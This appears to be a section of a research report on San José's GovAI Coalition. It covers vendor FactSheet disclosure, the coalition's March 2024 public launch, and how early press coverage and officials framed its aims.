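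The FactSheet count also seems to have stalled. Slides from around June 2024 list 13 vendors, with 40 more "in the process". If each of these vendors submitted one form, that would account for nearly all of the 50-odd FactSheets reported in August 2025. The number of member agencies almost tripled over the same period, which should have led to more disclosure if pooled demand were working as the organisers hoped. Some vendors may have sent their forms directly to agencies as part of a bid, so the Registry may undercount them.

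Other counts also vary. Kuehnert and colleagues analysed 39 completed FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, fewer than the coalition had reported two months earlier. They also write that hundreds of vendors use the form, but they cite an article by Sharma and Adler that gives only a membership figure for the coalition. The coalition's August 2025 slides mention over 100 cooperative purchasing contracts in one place and over 50 contracts in the hub in another. Both figures could be right if agencies submitted more contracts than the coalition posted.

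Many of the FactSheets that did arrive gave little detail. Kuehnert and colleagues scored them from 1 to 3 on a transparency scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. Sixteen of the 39 got the top score for explaining the product's purpose and limits. But 22 got the lowest score on training data, and 21 reported no performance results, though 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Another reported how much time its product saved in writing reports, which doesn't measure how often the reports are wrong.

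Vendors had submitted these forms to the Registry, so they are weak evidence of what a company would disclose if a contract depended on it. Publishing the forms may also have made vendors more guarded. One vendor told the researchers that public records requests could put its answers "right into your competitor's hands". Agencies need open FactSheets to compare products, but vendors may answer more frankly in private.

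Sharma and Adler report that members had more success with the FactSheet as a group than separately, but they don't name a vendor that changed its position or count how many answered before and after. Kuehnert and colleagues describe a vendor that gave an agency useful answers, but for a different reason. The agency's privacy specialist said the company "felt safe in the relationship" and knew the questions were not a trap. Its answers were imperfect, and the two sides went on to improve the system together.

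## How the coalition went public and what the early press reported

San José planned a public launch from the beginning. The slides for the GovAI Coalition's meeting on 7 November 2023, apparently its first, listed an "open letter to vendors and public" among its planned products. The plan also included about four months for government agencies to work alone before others could join. According to the slides, more than 70 agencies were participating, but the city later recalled about 50, perhaps because some that signed up did not attend.

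### Why the organisers waited

The slides don't give a reason for the four-month wait, but the order of the work suggests that the organisers wanted members to agree on the FactSheet form before publicly telling vendors that agencies expected them to complete it. If San José had gone public in November, it could have complained about vendors but would have had no form to give them.

In a poll that the GovAI Coalition showed its members in December, only 9.1 per cent of respondents had an AI policy, while 45.5 per cent were drafting one and 45.5 per cent planned to. Those percentages could come from only 11 respondents, so the poll is weak evidence about the whole coalition.

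The organisers told members in November that they only wanted to decide what should trigger a review, not to define AI or create "perfection". Even so, two of the five deliverables they proposed that day were not really ready by March. The Registry had a sign-up form but few entries, and cooperative purchasing had become a goal for the following year. These two would arguably have put the most pressure on vendors.

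Companies and advocacy groups could join only after government members had settled the first version of the documents, so any objections they had could not shape the documents until the second version.

### The launch on 13 March 2024

The coalition published its open letter on 13 March 2024, together with the toolkit of policy templates, vendor forms and contract terms. San José's announcement, which MeriTalk SLG carried, included statements from three city officials.

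Mayor Matt Mahan presented leading the coalition as a natural role for San José, a centre of the AI industry. "It just makes sense for our city to lead the charge," he said, both in creating the technology and in using it responsibly. City Manager Jennifer Maguire talked about standards, residents' privacy and what the city's workforce could learn from other agencies. Tawfik credited the city's investment in its privacy office and recalled the "overwhelming response" to the city's AI guidelines from agencies worried about bias, privacy and cybersecurity.

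None of the three mentioned that some companies had refused to answer questions, although Tawfik wanted more influence over AI developers. The city had reasons to be polite, since it was inviting companies to join the coalition and also wanted them as employers. That spring, San José Spotlight reported that the city was looking for ways to attract AI companies and that Mahan considered it a prime location for them.

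News outlets also differed in how they described the open letter. StateScoop focused on giving local governments a voice in AI's future. CalMatters reported that the letter urged citizens to hold public agencies to high standards, while StateTech reported that it encouraged policymakers to use the toolkit. None of them described it as a demand on vendors, though the January outline listed that as one of the letter's three main messages.

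Member agencies also spread the news. The City of Tucson's 15 March notice described the coalition's purpose in almost the same words as Maguire's statement. Tucson's chief information officer, Chris Mazzarella, was more direct about the industry than the San José officials had been, saying he hoped to "drive the software industry toward ethical and effective design" of AI for government, at no cost to Tucson's residents.

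The GovAI Coalition launched with finished documents that other governments could sign and use immediately. By 23 April, it counted 150 cities that had adopted the open letter, though it didn't specify what adopting the letter involved. The templates were timely, because when the coalition asked agencies on 24 April about their progress on an AI policy, 67 of the 91 that answered were still researching or drafting one.

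### The public meeting of 27 March

Two weeks after the launch, the coalition opened a general meeting to the public. According to the City of San José, the meeting was meant to show how the coalition operated, and the city invited the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to present federal guidelines on AI. These guidelines were relevant to the coalition because it had written its templates to match federal policy, including President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In its review of the year, the GovAI Coalition (2024) listed the White House office first among "guests turned into partners".

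San José used the meeting to announce its own AI policy. According to Government Technology's *San Jose CIO*, the city manager had approved the policy, which built on the 2023 guidelines and followed the coalition's new template. The city was therefore using the template almost as soon as it published it. This gave other agencies a useful example but did little to test the template, since San José ran the coalition and its staff had facilitated the drafting.

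The audience asked how open the coalition would be from then on. In written answers that seem to come from this meeting, the GovAI Coalition said that most of the work would take place in committees that members could join, and that it would publish documents once they were more mature. Someone also asked whether cities were more consumers than developers of AI. The organisers agreed that they were consumers, but argued that cities could still shape AI's direction through what they bought.

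### What the first articles added

The coalition received a little press attention before the launch. Route Fifty's *Capturing AI’s potential needs a ‘two-way street’ between the feds and states* (2024) reported in January that Mahan had invited other mayors to join the coalition at a US Conference of Mayors meeting in Washington. He also said at the meeting that AI regulation should be "restrained", because overly strong rules could push innovation abroad. No other press report from before the launch was found.

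The City of San José's list of press coverage begins on 18 March 2024 with a Government Technology item headlined "San Jose Welcomes Participation in AI Coalition". Two longer articles followed on 21 March.

StateScoop interviewed Gehami and Tawfik and was the first outlet on the list to report vendors' "radio silence" as the reason for the coalition. Gehami also said that federal agencies had published AI frameworks but local governments often lacked the staff to work out the details, so it made sense to do that together.

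CalMatters covered the coalition in an article about California's new rules for buying generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. The rules require state agencies to assess the risks before using such a tool, assign an employee to monitor it, and send contracts to the state's technology department for review before signing them. Gehami had advised the state on the rules. The article also included his account of companies that called basic information proprietary.

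The commentary by Polsky and Doty, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 25 March, made the fullest case for using public purchasing to hold vendors to account. It is not independent coverage, because Doty worked for San José and helped to run the coalition. The piece discloses that one author "works for San José on AI issues", but not her role in the coalition. Polsky and Doty also overstated what membership meant, writing that a vendor contracting with a coalition member "will be required" to follow the standard clauses, when each agency could leave them out.

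Government Technology interviewed only Tawfik for its 1 April article, which was mostly about San José's own AI projects. He also made a practical argument for the coalition that the other early articles lacked. He said that AI specialists are hard for a city to hire, especially in Silicon Valley, and that if cities divide the work, no single city needs every kind of expertise. Government Technology later helped produce the coalition's first summit, as its sister publication Industry Insider disclosed, but there is no sign that this arrangement existed in April.

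On the same day, Tech Policy Press published *Cities Can Lead the Conversation on Responsible AI Use by Governments* (Jordan and Oetzel, 2024), an opinion piece that described the coalition as one of several efforts by cities to act ahead of the federal government. Boston had encouraged its staff to experiment with generative AI, while Chattanooga had banned it and then introduced it gradually. Jordan and Oetzel argued that large cities could review AI systems on behalf of small ones and put "demand-side pressure" on developers. Jordan was a sympathetic observer, since he worked for the National League of Cities, which was preparing its own AI playbook for local governments.

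The San José Spotlight article probably appeared in late April or May, because its figures for the coalition's size match the coalition's own count for 23 April, and by late June the coalition was reporting more agencies. In it, Tawfik said the coalition had clarified what governments needed to know from AI companies, such as how long a program stores private data. This was only partly true of the FactSheet, which has no entry for data retention.

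The Wall Street Journal published *How San Jose Is Using AI to Improve Government Services* on 23 June, according to the city's list. GZERO Media's *Can AI fix your city?* summarised the interview with Tawfik two days later. He talked about finding potholes before residents called about them and detecting graffiti immediately. By then the coalition appeared mainly as the place where San José shared what it learned.

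### Whose views the articles carried

The articles fall roughly into two groups, depending on whether they gave vendor secrecy as a reason for the coalition:

| Article | Who spoke about the coalition | Main emphasis | Vendor secrecy given as a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route Fifty, January | Mahan | Cooperation between governments | No |
| MeriTalk SLG, March | Mahan, Maguire, Tawfik | City leadership and responsible use | No |
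| StateScoop, 21 March | Gehami, Tawfik | Acting early; vendors' silence | Yes |
| CalMatters, 21 March | Gehami | California's purchasing rules | Yes |
| Polsky and Doty, 25 March | Doty, as co-author | Governments' buying power | Yes |
| Government Technology, 1 April | Tawfik | City leadership and AI projects | No |
| Jordan and Oetzel, 1 April | The two authors | Cities leading on responsible use | No, though they wanted more transparency |
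| San José Spotlight, spring | Tawfik, Anthony Fisher of Colorado | Setting safety rules early | No |

Every article that gave vendor secrecy as a reason relied on Gehami or Doty, both from the office that had sent out the questions. Tawfik more often compared AI with earlier technologies. He told StateScoop that governments had reacted too late to the internet and social media, and that it would probably be too late to act once AI had become a problem. He told San José Spotlight that parents would never send a child to the park with a new bike and no instructions, but that they had given children smartphones without any.

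The two men's jobs probably explain much of the difference. Gehami had to decide whether a particular product was safe to buy, which he couldn't do without the vendor's figures. Tawfik ran the technology department and had to persuade other officials that AI was worth both using and controlling. Their accounts don't conflict, but a reader who saw only the Tawfik interviews could easily have missed that the coalition began with a dispute over disclosure.

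None of these articles quoted an outside critic of the coalition or a vendor on it, so no company had to explain why it withheld an accuracy score. San José Spotlight quoted Ro Khanna, a member of Congress, but on the general need for federal and local safeguards. Reporters could have found companies to ask, because by 23 April, 30 vendors had registered with the coalition and eight of them had submitted FactSheets.

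CalMatters came closest to outside scrutiny because it reported the views of several people outside government. They were discussing California's rules, but some of their points applied equally to the coalition. Samantha Gordon of the advocacy group Tech Equity Collaborative had urged state senators to end AI contracts when tests show that a system is ineffective or harmful. A reporter could have asked whether the coalition's contract template let agencies do this. Sandra Barreiro of the Service Employees International Union wanted agencies to consult rank-and-file workers before signing, and the coalition had drafted its first documents without giving unions a formal role.

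### Harmful systems that are not generative

Gehami told CalMatters that California's rules were a net positive and a good foundation, but that "some of the most harmful AIs are not what people will call generative". The article gave the example of California's unemployment agency, which had used a fraud detection algorithm made by Thomson Reuters. A 2022 report by the state's Legislative Analyst's Office found that the agency had denied more than 600,000 claims when it started using the algorithm. The algorithm scored claims for signs of fraud and did not generate anything, so the new rules would not have covered it.

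Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had examined state agencies' AI contracts across the US and told CalMatters that about half involved fraud detection. The contracts were worth more than $700 million in total.

The GovAI Coalition's policy template is broader than California's rules in this respect. In its March guide, the coalition says the policy is meant to cover every AI system an agency deploys. A city that adopted it would have to review a fraud detector as well as a chatbot, if its staff recognised the fraud detector as AI.

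In the November 2023 slides, the GovAI Coalition described a San José trial that would use cameras on city vehicles to find problems in the streets. Possible targets included potholes and graffiti, but also "tent encampments" and "lived-in vehicles". Tawfik discussed the trial with Government Technology in April, and the article listed only potholes, vehicles and illegally dumped objects. GZERO Media reported in June that opponents thought the camera cars could harm homeless people and invade their privacy, and that the city had dropped its plan to collect data on vehicles used as shelter.
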